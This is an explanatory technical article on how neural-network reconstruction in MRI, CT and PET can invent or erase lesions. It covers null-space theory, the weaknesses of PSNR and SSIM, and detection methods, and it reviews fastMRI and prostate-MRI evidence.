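# Detecting fabricated structure from generative models in clinical imaging pipelines

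## From scanner measurements to image, and where a learned model fills in

MRI, CT and PET scanners record signals, and a computer calculates an image from them. Neural networks became part of this calculation around 2016, and hospitals now use them to shorten MRI scans and lower the radiation dose of CT and PET. These networks sometimes produce fabricated structure, which is plausible but false image content, such as a lesion the patient does not have or healthy-looking tissue where there is a lesion. An image with such an error can still look excellent.

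### What the scanner records

An MRI scanner applies a sequence of magnetic fields, and the body responds with a faint radio signal that a receiver coil picks up. Each number from the coil gives the strength, across the whole slice, of one spatial frequency, roughly a pattern of stripes of a certain width and direction. The table of these numbers is called k-space, and when it is complete, an inverse Fourier transform turns it into an image. A CT scanner measures how strongly the body weakens X-rays along many straight paths. A PET scanner counts pairs of gamma rays from an injected tracer, and each pair narrows its origin only to somewhere along a line.

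One equation covers all three machines to a good approximation:

y = Ax + e

Here x is the unknown image, written as a list of pixel values, and y is the list of measurements. A is the forward model, a mathematical description of how the scanner turns a body into measurements. In practice, it is a table of weights with one row per measurement and one column per pixel. The last term, e, is noise. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, point out that engineers often know A precisely, but may know it only partly if the patient moves or the magnetic field is uneven.

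Suppose a body has just two pixels and the scanner records only their sum. Then A is the single row (1, 1). A noiseless reading of 10 fits (5, 5), (9, 1) and infinitely many other pairs equally well. These pairs differ by multiples of (1, −1), which raise one pixel by as much as they lower the other, so the sum stays the same. The changes that leave the measurements unchanged form the null space of A. Any image is the sum of a part that the measurements determine and a part in the null space. For (9, 1), these parts are (5, 5) and (4, −4), and the reading of 10 gives no information about the second. *On Hallucinations in Tomographic Image Reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2021) works out this split for medical scanners in general and calls the null part "invisible" to the imaging system.

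Noise increases the range of image changes that the scanner can't detect. If the scanner also measures one hundredth of the difference between the two pixels, it should read 0 for (5, 5) and 0.08 for (9, 1). With noise of around 0.1, the two are still indistinguishable, and dividing the reading by 0.01 to recover the difference also multiplies the noise by a hundred. Bhadra and colleagues therefore use a generalised null space, which also includes changes that the scanner measures too weakly for a stable estimate.

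### Fewer measurements and noisier ones

An MRI examination can easily take more than 30 minutes, and the number of k-space samples limits its speed. Undersampling shortens the scan by skipping some of these samples. The acceleration factor is how many times fewer measurements the scanner takes than a full scan needs. *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018) released a large public set of raw MRI data, together with test scans at factors of 4 and 8. The fourfold scans keep the central 8% of k-space lines, which hold the lowest frequencies, and spread the other sampled lines over the rest of k-space. Out of 320 lines, a fourfold scan keeps about 80, some 26 of them in the centre, and an eightfold scan keeps about 40, with 13 in the centre. The gaps therefore fall mostly among the higher frequencies, which carry edges and small details.

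At a factor of 4, the measurements can still determine more than a quarter of the image, because modern scanners use several coils at once. Each coil is most sensitive to the region nearest to it and adds its own rows to A. As long as the measurements from all coils together outnumber the pixels, ordinary least squares can in theory still solve for the image. In practice, the regions the coils detect overlap and the calculation amplifies noise, so hospitals that relied on this method alone, as Zbontar and colleagues report, typically stopped at a factor of two or three.

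CT and PET mostly lose information to noise. X-ray detectors count photons, and the random error of a count grows with its square root, so 10,000 photons come with an uncertainty of about 1% and 2,500 photons with about 2%. Cutting the dose to a quarter therefore doubles the relative noise. The standard CT method, filtered back projection, sharpens each X-ray view and smears it back across the image along the paths the rays took. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) explains that the method gives unreliable readings as much weight as reliable ones and that its filter amplifies their fluctuations. The image turns grainy, and streaks appear along paths through dense parts of the body such as the shoulders.

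### What supplies the missing part

If the measurements fit many images, something else has to choose among them. That something is a prior, an assumption about what bodies look like. Classical methods write it down by hand and search for the image x that makes

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

as small as possible. The first term measures the mismatch between the actual measurements and those that the forward model predicts from x. When the two agree to within the noise, the image has data consistency. R(x) is a penalty on unlikely images, and the number λ sets its weight. In the two-pixel case, a penalty on the difference between neighbours, (x₁ − x₂)², selects (5, 5). That is right for a patient with uniform tissue. For a patient whose tissue is really (9, 1), with a bright lesion in the first pixel, the method has removed the lesion, and the result still fits the data perfectly.

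Compressed sensing, a family of methods from 2006 onwards, uses more refined penalties of this kind, for instance on images that need many coefficients in a wavelet transform. These priors also fail, usually by smoothing detail away, but this kind of failure is familiar. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who notices that a smoothing option has blurred a lesion and switches it off.

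Learned reconstruction replaces the hand-written penalty with a neural network. The most common method trains the network on many pairs of degraded measurements and good images, adjusting it until its outputs are close to the good images on average. The network learns a much richer prior, which includes what knees and livers look like, whereas the older methods assumed only smoothness. But it learns this prior from images of other people. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stress in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that AI by itself cannot add information about the individual patient to an image.

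In the two-pixel scanner, even a perfectly trained network can remove a lesion or invent one. Suppose that of every 100 patients with a reading of 10, 99 have pixel values of (5, 5) and one, who has a lesion, has (9, 1). A network that minimises average squared error will output the mean, (5.04, 4.96), in which the lesion keeps 1% of its contrast. With absolute error, which Zbontar and colleagues used to train their baseline networks, the best output is the median, exactly (5, 5), and the lesion is gone. A generative model that draws its answer at random from the correct distribution gives one healthy patient in 100 a lesion, and gives 99 in 100 patients with a lesion a clean scan. All these outputs fit the measurement. Real scanners measure much more than one sum, so such errors are far less likely, but better training does not remove their cause. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*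 (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) proves theorems on how much of this error is unavoidable.

### The families of learned models

The simplest type is a denoiser, which takes a finished image that is grainy or blurred and returns a cleaner one, often by predicting the noise and subtracting it. Super-resolution networks also work on finished images, and output a finer pixel grid than the scan supports. These tools are easy to install because they don't need the raw data, but without it they can't check their output against what the scanner measured.

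Other networks have the physics built in. An unrolled network imitates the step-by-step search of the classical methods, with a trained network N in place of the penalty. In the version that Heckel and colleagues describe, each step computes

new x = x − ηAᵀ(Ax − y) + N(x)

where Aᵀ, the transpose of A, spreads the mismatch back over the pixels and η sets the step size. (Plug-and-play methods are close relatives: they insert a denoiser, trained separately, into the same kind of loop.) Unrolled networks are among the best performers in MRI, and the correction towards the data does catch many errors. It cannot catch all of them. Start the two-pixel example at (5, 5) and let the network add (3, −1), which gives (8, 4). The sum is now 12, which is 2 too high. With η at one half, the correction takes 1 off each pixel, for a result of (7, 3). The sum is right again. The false difference of 4 between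 the pixels is still there, because this correction only ever moves both pixels together.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training pushes the generator towards images that pass as real, but a realistic image may not match the patient. Heckel and colleagues note that a generator's images do not necessarily agree with the measurements, and that several groups have added steps or penalties to enforce agreement.

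Diffusion models are the newest of the main families. They learn to turn random noise into an image through many small denoising steps, and for reconstruction each step also adjusts the image towards agreement with the measurements. Because the prior and the forward model are separate, the same trained model can be used with different sampling patterns. Different starting noise gives different images from the same scan, and researchers use the spread among them as a measure of uncertainty.

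### Where the models sit in a hospital

A scan passes through several computers before anyone reads it, and a learned model can run on almost any of them. The first is the scanner itself, where a network may clean the raw measurements, take part in the reconstruction, or refine the reconstructed image before it leaves the console. *Dose‑dependent image quality behavior of recently introduced clinical deep learning CT reconstruction* (Meier, Somasundaram and Brady, 2026) lists CT products from Canon, GE HealthCare, United Imaging and Philips, as well as two, PixelShine and ClariCT.AI, that do not depend on the make of scanner. Meier et al. tested Canon's super-resolution product, PIQE, at 1024 by 1024 pixels, while conventional reconstruction on the same scanner offers only 512 by 512.

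Raw data are often discarded at this stage. Zbontar and colleagues could obtain only the processed images from 20,000 clinical knee and brain examinations because the raw data had been discarded during acquisition. If someone later doubts a structure in one of these images, they have no measurements to compare it with.

Later in the pipeline, some networks turn one image into another. In nuclear medicine, which includes PET and the related method SPECT, they remove noise from scans made with little tracer. They also correct for the gamma rays that the body absorbs, which normally requires a CT scan. Modality synthesis generates one kind of scan from another, such as CT from MRI. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, known as the DREAM report, suggest that synthetic CT may be more suitable for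 correcting PET images than for diagnosis. Radiologists would not need to look at a synthetic CT used this way, and an error in it would appear only as wrong brightness in the PET image.

Software that outlines organs, measures brain volumes or flags nodules sometimes processes the reconstructed image before a radiologist sees it. Qurashi warns that learned reconstruction can change how such software performs. The software may include in its measurements a fabricated structure that a human would find odd.

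### Invented and erased structure

Fabricated structure comes in two forms. Invented structure is anatomy or a lesion that appears in the image but not in the patient. Erased structure is real anatomy or a real lesion that the model has removed or replaced with normal-looking tissue. Most of the literature uses the term "hallucination", and researchers disagree on whether it covers both forms.

Xia and colleagues use "hallucination" only for a realistic-looking abnormality or artifact that AI has made up. They call an omitted lesion an "illusion" because, they reason, the model has misread something that was there rather than made something up. They also count uniform errors in brightness as illusions, and they reserve "delusion" for gross mistakes such as an extra organ, which they say are rare in their field. They accept that illusions matter clinically but leave them out of scope. Kc,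 Zeng and colleagues (2026), also at the FDA, count both "additive" and "subtractive" errors as hallucinations in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, which proposes a method for finding them by comparison with a reference scan.

Some definitions use other criteria. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) counts false content as a hallucination only if the reconstruction procedure introduces or strongly amplifies it, and does not count blur or missing texture. Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as an error that the user could mistake for the truth, whether or not it affects the task. Under this definition, whether an error counts depends on who is looking, but plausible errors do deserve separate attention. Granstedt and colleagues argue that a system that makes fewer harmful errors than the one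 it replaced could still leave patients worse off if its errors are the kind that experts miss.

The narrow definition matches the ordinary meaning of "hallucinate", which is to perceive something absent, but it leaves a serious gap in testing. A model that erased every lesion and invented none would have a hallucination rate of zero. Mathematically, inventing a lesion by changing (5, 5) to (9, 1) and erasing one by changing (9, 1) to (5, 5) are the same null-space change with opposite signs. Where no true image exists for comparison, Xia and colleagues instead check whether the measurement supports the structure. That check can't distinguish a real lesion from an invented one in this example, because a reading of 10 supports a real (9, 1) no more than a false one.

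Below, fabricated structure includes invented features and the erasure of real ones. A lesion replaced by convincing healthy tissue counts, but plain blur does not, since a reader can see that detail is missing. The term "hallucination" appears only where a source's own usage matters.

### Why the usual scores miss it

Researchers mostly grade reconstruction methods by two scores, PSNR and SSIM. Both compare the output with a reference image, the image from a full-quality scan of the same patient. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all pixels of the squared difference between the two images:

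PSNR = 10 log₁₀(max² / MSE)

Here max is the brightest value in the reference. The result is in decibels (dB), and higher is better. *Deep Learning for Brain MRI Artifact Correction*, a review of studies from 2020 to 2025, treats 30 dB or less as severe degradation and more than 40 dB as outstanding. Most of the methods it reviewed scored above 30 dB, and the largest group scored between 32.5 and 37.5 dB.

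An image of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 pixels. If brightness ranges from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.02 per pixel, the MSE is 0.0004 and the PSNR is 33.98 dB. A false lesion 6 pixels wide and 6 high would be about 3 mm across at the resolution of the fastMRI knee scans. If it is brighter than its surroundings by 0.2, it adds 36 × 0.04 = 1.44 to the sum of squared errors. This raises the MSE by 0.000014 and lowers the PSNR by 0.15 dB, to 33.83 dB. Zbontar and colleagues compute PSNR over a whole stack of slices. If the stack has 35 slices and the lesion appears in only one, the PSNR falls by about 0.004 dB.

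A slightly smoother image more than makes up for the PSNR lost by inventing a lesion. If a second model leaves a typical error of 0.019 and also invents the lesion, it scores 34.26 dB on the single slice, higher than the first model, which invented nothing. PSNR also depends on the choice of scale. One bright spot that doubles max adds 6 dB, even though every error is unchanged. *M3-Score* (2026), which proposes other measures for generated radiology images, cites earlier work showing that PSNR depends strongly on how researchers normalise brightness.

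SSIM, the structural similarity index, looks at small windows instead of single pixels. For each window it computes

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness of the output and the reference in that window, σ₁² and σ₂² their variances, σ₁₂ the covariance between them, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that keep the division stable. Identical windows score 1. This does respond to structure, and inside the false lesion the score may fall sharply. But the figure that papers usually report is the average over all windows. With the 7 by 7 windows of the fastMRI benchmark, 144 of the 98,596 window positions in the example touch the lesion. If every one of them dropped from 0.95 to 0, the average would go from 0.95 to 0.9486.

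Delfino and colleagues show the effect on a brain scan from the fastMRI set, to which they added a simulated lesion. Both a conventional method and a neural network reproduced the lesion at fourfold acceleration and lost it at eightfold. The conventional eightfold image looked plainly unfit for diagnosis, but the network's looked good enough to use. The network's eightfold image even had a lower root mean squared error, and so scored better, than the conventional fourfold image, which still showed the lesion. This is a single image with a simulated lesion, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

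## Checking what the measurements can settle

PSNR and SSIM need a reference image, which doesn't exist for a patient who has had only a fast scan. The hospital may still have the measurements from that scan. Together with the forward model, they can rule out some errors in the image but not others.

### The data-consistency check

The check applies the forward model A to a finished image x̂ and compares the result, Ax̂, with the measurements y. If they differ by more than noise would explain, either the image or the forward model is wrong.

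A pass means much less, because a null-space change to x̂ doesn't change Ax̂. If a lesion lies in the null space, the check gives the same result whether the image shows the lesion or healthy tissue in its place.

Noise lets further errors through. Iagaru and colleagues call an image consistent if Ax̂ lies within a distance ε of y, where ε is the largest total noise they allow for and distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. They prove that a false detail in a consistent image can change the measurements by at most 2ε, which is a loose limit. A fourfold scan with one coil and 320 by 320 pixels takes 80 × 320 = 25,600 readings. If each has noise of about 1, the total noise is about √25,600 = 160. A test for one particular pattern would clearly detect an invented detail that changes the readings by a total of 10. In the overall check, the same detail raises the total only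 from 160 to 160.3, which is less than the variation of about 0.7 from scan to scan. The check can therefore pass a detail that a closer examination of the same data would rule out.

### Splitting the error in two

Bhadra and colleagues separate the errors that the measurements could have prevented from the rest. They use a singular value decomposition to split A into image patterns, ordered by how strongly the scanner measures each one. They then build the pseudoinverse A⁺ from the strongly measured patterns. A⁺ turns measurements into an image with no null-space part. In single-coil MRI, applying A⁺ means filling the skipped k-space samples with zeros and taking the inverse Fourier transform.

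Take the two-pixel scanner that records only the sum, and suppose the true pixels are (9, 1), the reading is 10 and a network outputs (6, 5). The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Apply A⁺ to the reading. This gives (5, 5), the part of the image that the data determine.
2. Find the measured part of the output. Its pixels add up to 11, so this part is (5.5, 5.5).
3. Subtract the first result from the second. The error in the measured part is (0.5, 0.5).
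4. Compare the null-space parts. The output has (6, 5) − (5.5, 5.5) = (0.5, −0.5), and the truth has (9, 1) − (5, 5) = (4, −4). The null-space error is the difference, (−3.5, 3.5).

The two errors add up to the total, (−3, 4). The first three steps use only the scan and the output, and a data-consistency step inside the network could have corrected the error they reveal. The fourth step shows that most of the lesion is missing, but it requires the true image.

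As an exception to their definition, Bhadra and colleagues set the null-space map to zero wherever the output has no null-space part, reasoning that no prior has added anything there. The map for an output of (5, 5) is therefore zero, even though the lesion has been erased.

A raw map of this kind contains many small, scattered errors. To find coherent structures, the method masks out everything beyond the head, evens out the contrast and blurs the map slightly. It then keeps the top 5% of values and discards connected regions of fewer than 100 pixels. Because the cut-off is a percentile, a good reconstruction has about as many pixels above it as a bad one, so the result shows where the worst errors are but not how bad they are. The size filter could also discard a small lesion. The false lesion in the PSNR example covered 36 pixels and would pass the filter only if the blurring enlarged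 it to at least 100.

The test used simulated single-coil MRI at threefold acceleration. A network trained on 2,500 adult brain images reconstructed 69 other adult images and 69 images from a study of epilepsy surgery in children, which were made on different scanners. Within the marked regions, the network's median SSIM was 0.84 for the adults and 0.75 for the children. Two methods that need no training images did slightly better on the children. Total variation, a classical penalty, rose from 0.71 for the adults to 0.73 for the children, and deep image prior, which fits an untrained network to the one scan, rose from 0.73 to 0.76. The trained network's large lead in these regions disappeared when the patients and scanners changed.

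The simulation also included small phase errors in the measurements, which the forward model did not account for. These errors produced a false structure in the images from all three methods. The structure appeared in the ordinary error map but was correctly absent from the null-space map, because no prior had caused it.

Computing a null-space map requires the true image, which nobody has for an actual patient. Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) point out in *CHEM* that the maps also rely on explicit knowledge of A. The full decomposition often takes too much computation for large scans, although there are approximations that take less. Developers can use the maps to study a method on test data, but a radiologist checking a doubtful scan needs another method.

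### How a detail carries over to another patient

Some null-space errors follow directly from a network's correct reconstructions, as Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) prove in *The troublesome kernel*. Let x be a healthy patient's image and d a detail, such as a lesion, that the scanner barely registers, so that its contribution to the measurements, Ad, is small. A patient with the lesion produces the measurements A(x + d) = Ax + Ad. If the noise in the healthy patient's scan happens to be Ad, that scan produces the same measurements. A network that correctly returns x + d for the patient with the lesion must then also return it for the healthy patient.

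If d lies entirely in the null space, Ad is zero and the error can occur without noise. If d is only close to the null space, a stable network (one whose output changes little when its input changes little) will make nearly the same mistake for all noise patterns close to Ad, so stability doesn't protect against invented structure.

They demonstrate the effect with a brain image at fivefold acceleration. They added two artificial details to the image, a thumb and a Mickey Mouse, and trained a network to recover the result accurately. When they removed the Mickey Mouse and simulated the scan again, the network put it back. The thumb did not transfer. This is consistent with the theory, under which only a detail that hardly affects the measurements has to transfer.

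A network that gets both patients right becomes unstable. In the two-pixel scanner with a weak second reading, that reading is 0 for (5, 5) and 0.08 for (9, 1). To return the right image in both cases, the network has to change its output by √(4² + 4²) = 5.66 when the input changes by 0.08, a magnification of about 71. With noise of around 0.1 in that reading, false lesions would regularly appear in healthy patients' images. Gottschling and colleagues prove that this trade-off between accuracy and stability holds for every reconstruction method, including classical ones.

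Another of their theorems shows that, for any method that does well on a finite set of images, such as its training set, there are infinitely many larger classes of images that contain this set and on which the method hallucinates with high probability. The theorem does not establish that real human brains form one of these classes. It also shows that if the class of possible images is known, there are networks that don't hallucinate on it, and an algorithm can compute them. The risk of hallucination therefore depends heavily on which images are anatomically possible and how many of those fit the same scan.

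### How different the possible patients are

Iagaru and colleagues (two of whom, Gottschling and Hansen, also wrote the earlier paper) make this the centre of their theory. They start from a set of realistic images, which in practice may be a large collection of scans. The feasible set of a measurement y contains every realistic image that could have produced y with noise below ε. Its diameter is the largest distance between any two of its images. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter for any measurement the scanner could record.

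If (5, 5) and (9, 1) are the only realistic bodies, both are consistent with a reading of 10, and the feasible set has a diameter of 5.66. If anatomy excluded (9, 1), only (5, 5) would remain and the diameter would be zero, so the null space would cause no ambiguity even though it would be just as large.

The diameter limits every possible method. Let x and x′ be the two images furthest apart, and let z be whatever image the method outputs. The path from x to x′ by way of z can't be shorter than the direct one:

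‖x − z‖ + ‖z − x′‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖

At least one of the two distances on the left is therefore at least half the diameter. In the example, half the diameter is 2.83. An output of (7, 3) is off by that much for both patients and shows a half-strength lesion that neither of them has. An output of (5, 5) is exactly right for one patient and off by 5.66 for the other. More training data or computing power can't lower the half-diameter bound, but the bound applies to the worse of the two cases, so the error for the actual patient may be smaller. A realistic and consistent output is itself in the feasible set, so its error can't exceed the full diameter.

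The paper's central theorem states exactly when a method transfers a false detail. By its definition, a method hallucinates the detail d on a patient x, with size η, over some set of noise patterns, if the following hold:

- x + d is itself a realistic image.
- For every noise pattern in the set, the output is within η of x + d and at least η away from x.
- For at least one of them, x + d is among the method's outputs.

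Suppose a consistent method has realistic outputs and η is at most half the size of d. By the theorem, the transfer happens if and only if the method is accurate on x + d. Accurate here means that when the same readings are treated as a scan of x + d, every output is within η of x + d and at least one output equals x + d exactly.

This follows because two different images can produce the same measurements. A scan of x with noise e gives the same data as a scan of x + d with noise e − Ad. An output within η of x + d is a good result if the patient has the detail d, but otherwise it is wrong by at least η, since d is at least 2η in size. The 2020 paper proved that too much accuracy is sufficient for a transfer, and the new theorem shows that, for such methods, it is also necessary.

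The condition is useful because developers can test accuracy on x + d by simulation, without knowing the truth about any particular patient. But they learn only that the method would be wrong if the patient's true image were x, and the scan still can't show whether that image is x or x + d.

Under a further theorem, some transfers are inevitable. If a feasible set has a diameter above zero, any consistent method whose outputs for that measurement lie close together will hallucinate some detail of every size up to half the diameter. So will any method that is too stable. For this reason, Iagaru and colleagues argue that adding noise to the training data, a common way to make networks more stable, does not prevent hallucinations. Taking more or better measurements helps because it shrinks the feasible sets. The theorem does not apply to a generative model that actually returns the widely different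 images possible for one scan.

### Two procedures for finding alternatives

Applying the theory to a scan requires a second realistic image that fits the same data. Iagaru and colleagues give two ways to find one.

The first is a search, which needs no reconstruction. It takes a large collection of images and simulates a scan of each one. For a new measurement y, it keeps the images whose simulated scans match y to within the noise and picks the two that differ most. Half the distance between them is a lower bound on the worst-case error of any method on that scan. An expert looks at the pair. If one image shows a tumour and the other doesn't, the scan alone can't determine whether there is a tumour.

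The search can reveal a problem but can't rule one out, because the collection contains only some of the possible anatomy and so the search usually underestimates the diameter. The estimate rises toward the true value as the collection grows. If no image in the collection matches the scan, the search gives no answer.

The second procedure starts from a reconstruction and a specific doubt, such as whether the network has missed a cyst at a certain place. It works only if A is known and linear:

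1. Check that the reconstruction z is consistent with the measurements and looks realistic.
2. Find a cyst in another image, move it to the place in question and subtract z there. The difference is the candidate detail.
3. Project this detail onto the null space, which removes everything that the scanner would have registered.
4. Add what remains to z, and blend the edges to hide the join.

The new image fits the scan about as well as z did, apart from small mismatches due to the blending. If it shows a convincing cyst, the data are consistent with the patient having one, and the reconstruction can't be trusted to rule it out. If the cyst has vanished or become anatomically impossible, a real one would have shown up in the scan data. To test whether the network invented a lesion, one pastes normal tissue over it in the same way.

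The two-pixel scanner shows both outcomes. Pasting (9, 1) over (5, 5) makes a difference of (4, −4), which leaves the sum unchanged, so the projection keeps all of it. Pasting in (9, 5) instead adds a lesion without darkening the pixel beside it. That difference is (4, 0), which projects to (2, −2) and gives (7, 3). The projection has halved the lesion's added brightness and darkened the pixel beside it. If real tissue never looks like that, the reading of 10 rules this lesion out.

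The procedure tests only the details that somebody thinks to try, one question at a time. A person also has to judge whether the result looks realistic.

### Tests on digits and brain scans

Iagaru and colleagues first tested the theory on handwritten digits, where anyone can recognise an error. They shrank images from 28 by 28 pixels to 12 by 12 and trained three copies of a network to restore them, one each for noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 in the small images. For comparison, the small versions of the most similar digits are 0.2 to 0.4 apart. They left the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set.

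On the first 100 test images, the network trained without noise produced no false digits, and it even restored 1s, 3s and 4s, which were absent from its training data. No two digits in the collection have identical small versions, so the worst-case kernel size was zero. The network trained with noise of 0.3 hallucinated some digits, and the one trained with 0.6 hallucinated more often and more severely. Every output from these two networks passed the data-consistency check. When a network turns a 4 into a well-formed 9, the 9 fits the blurred input to within the noise.

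To apply the formal definition to that 4, the researchers simulated 50 noisy scans of the false 9. Each time, the network returned something closer to the 9 than to the 4. This case met the definition for sizes from 0.70 to 0.90. However, a 7 that the network had restored correctly also met it, for sizes from 0.17 to 0.37. The definition alone therefore doesn't separate a wrong digit from a harmless difference in the pen stroke. Someone has to decide what size matters, and for medical images the paper leaves this to clinical experts.

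For MRI, they simulated an eightfold-accelerated single-coil scan from the fastMRI brain images and used the project's baseline network, a U-Net. They examined the pairs with the most similar measurements among more than 16,500 slices, but found none that shared a feasible set. Since nobody knows the right noise level for this problem, they checked whether the U-Net's outputs still showed the details that distinguished the two slices in a pair. The outputs did show them, so the measurements differed by more than noise.

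Eightfold scans may still be ambiguous, because 16,500 examples cover very little of what is possible. For satellite photographs, the researchers addressed this problem by cutting 179 images into more than 160,000 small patches. This works because each pixel of the coarse photograph depends only on the ground near it. The same method can't be used for MRI, where each reading depends on the whole slice.

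The pasting procedure worked on the brain scans. In four examples, the researchers added blood vessels, removed some, replaced the central ventricle (a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain) and inserted a pineal cyst. All four altered images looked realistic and had almost the same measurements as the originals. When the U-Net reconstructed a simulated scan of each altered image, the result did not show the alteration, so a patient who really had that cyst would have received an image without it.

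A fifth example was an attempt to insert a mass. The scanner registers a substantial part of the mass, so the projection distorted it, and it was unclear whether the result still looked realistic. A network whose output must match the measurements could not hallucinate the original mass there.

They also repeated one case with ten noise patterns. When the patient had the pasted anomaly, all the outputs they counted were about 94 times closer to the image without it than to the true image. When the patient didn't have it, the network never added it. In this case the network always produced the ordinary anatomy, which is harmless for most patients but wrong for those with something unusual.

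The researchers needed many image pairs to compare the half-diameter bound with actual errors, so they automatically swapped the central ventricles between scans. Of 2,000 pairs, 1,686 remained after they removed those whose measurements differed too much or whose reconstructions were inconsistent or too inaccurate. The larger of the two errors in each pair was rarely as small as the bound, but it was of the same order of magnitude. To reach the bound, the U-Net would have to output the average of the two images, but it usually produced an image that matched neither.

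These experiments show that a standard network can lose a cyst in a way that can't be detected from the data, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Eightfold acceleration with a single coil is a hard case. Clinical scanners use several coils, so fewer cysts could be lost this way.

### The price of a realistic look

When several images fit a scan, a method can return a blurred average or one sharp guess. In the earlier example, with one lesion among 100 patients, the average has a mean squared error of 0.158 per pixel. The generative model that draws its answer at random produces only realistic images, but its mean squared error is 0.317, twice as much. Blau and Michaeli proved in 2018 that this conflict between realism and accuracy holds in general. A method can always achieve perfect realism while losing at most 3 dB of PSNR, which corresponds to doubling the mean squared error.

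Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, prove a similar result for uncertainty. They measure it by the entropy power of the error, a number for how widely the error spreads, which equals the variance when the error has a normal distribution. The inherent uncertainty of a problem is the entropy power of the true image once the measurements are known, and no method can go below it. For perceptual quality, they use a divergence P, which is zero when the method's outputs for a given measurement have the same distribution as the true images that could have produced it. With one common choice of divergence, the lowest possible uncertainty is at least η times the inherent uncertainty, where

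η = 2a − √((2a − 1)² − 1), with a = e^(2P/m)

and m is the number of pixels. When P is large, η is close to 1. At P = 0, a is 1 and η is 2, so perfectly realistic outputs have at least twice the inherent uncertainty. The rise is steepest just before perfection, and with more pixels η is higher for the same P.

The factor of two is easiest to see with one pixel. If its brightness has a variance of 1 across patients and the scan adds noise with a variance of 1, a variance of 0.5 remains once the scan is known. A perfectly realistic method draws its answer from this remaining distribution, independently of the true value. The true value and the answer each have a variance of 0.5, so the error has a variance of 1. Ignoring the scan and always guessing the population average would give the same error variance.

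Cohen and colleagues tested the trade-off on photographs, enlarging small ones and filling in missing parts of others. No method combined high perceptual quality with low uncertainty. Because entropy power is impractical to estimate for whole images, they used a simpler upper bound in its place. They did not test any medical scans.

For medical images, the trade-off has narrower consequences than the paper's title suggests. Entropy power measures only spread, so a constant error doesn't affect it. A network that always gives the same output for the same scan has the minimum uncertainty by this measure, even if that output is blank. P = 0 also requires more than realistic individual images. A network that always returned (5, 5) for a reading of 10 would produce a realistic image every time, with a mean squared error of only 0.16, but would miss every lesion. Its perceptual quality is poor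 by the paper's definition because it never shows the rarer anatomy, but a radiologist couldn't tell that from a single image.

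## Estimating the risk in a learned reconstruction from the clinical evidence

How often a learned reconstruction misleads a radiologist depends on scan speed, lesion size and the product, so researchers can't calculate the rate from theory alone. They have looked for it in patients' scans, at first almost by accident during a public competition.

### The 2020 fastMRI challenge

In 2020 the fastMRI project invited research teams to reconstruct brain scans from reduced measurements. One track used fourfold acceleration and another eightfold. A transfer track tested the networks on scanners from manufacturers absent from the training data. SSIM was the main score, and radiologists also rated visual quality on a five-point scale.

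*Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two kinds of score mostly agreed. But the radiologists noticed that some networks had made brain abnormalities look like normal structures. Iagaru and colleagues note that false structure appeared even among the highest-ranked entries. Heckel and colleagues report that all the top entries were networks trained end to end on pairs of measurements and finished images. The problem is therefore not confined to weak methods or to diffusion models that draw an image at random.

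We can't estimate from the challenge how common such errors are, because the radiologists were rating visual quality and noticed the false structures incidentally. Nobody checked each lesion to count how many the reconstructions preserved.

### Cancer detection in faster prostate scans

Van Lohuizen and colleagues used software to get a count. Their data were prostate MRI scans of 1,535 patients from three Dutch hospitals, on which experienced radiologists had outlined every lesion they considered likely to be a significant cancer. They simulated fourfold and eightfold acceleration on the T2-weighted images, which show the gland's anatomy, and trained a U-Net to restore them. A second network, trained on the full scans, then searched the restored images for cancer. They kept 306 patients out of all training for the final test.

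The search network gives every point in the prostate a likelihood of cancer. Lowering the threshold for an alarm finds more lesions but also raises more false alarms. The researchers plotted the share of lesions found against the number of false alarms per patient. The detection score is the area under this curve between 0.1 and 2.5 false alarms per patient. That range is 2.4 wide, so a perfect detector would score 2.4, and dividing a score by 2.4 gives the average share of lesions found across the range.

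| Image | SSIM | Detection score | Average share of lesions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 1 (the reference) | 1.58 | 66% |
| Fourfold, no network | 0.68 | 1.29 | 54% |
| Fourfold, U-Net | 0.78 | 1.33 | 55% |
| Eightfold, no network | 0.51 | 0.95 | 40% |
| Eightfold, U-Net | 0.67 | 1.12 | 47% |

SSIM rose compared with the same fast scan before the U-Net processed it, but detection fell compared with the full scan. Compared with the unprocessed fast scan, detection rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance (p = 0.37 at fourfold and 0.067 at eightfold). So the results don't show that the U-Net removed cancers that were still visible in its input. Most of the loss came from the missing measurements, and the network made the image look better without bringing the cancers back. The processed image may therefore mislead a radiologist more than the unprocessed one, which at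 least looks poor.

In one patient, the fourfold reconstruction contained a subtle break in brightness at the edge of the gland, and the search network marked a lesion there that it had not marked on the full scan. In another, the network found a lesion on the full scan but missed it on the reconstruction. Counted by patient, the main harm was extra false alarms. At the chosen threshold, the software caught 84% of patients with likely cancer, whether it read the full scans or the fourfold reconstructions. For every 100 patients without likely cancer, it would have raised 25 false alarms on the full scans and 46 on the reconstructions.

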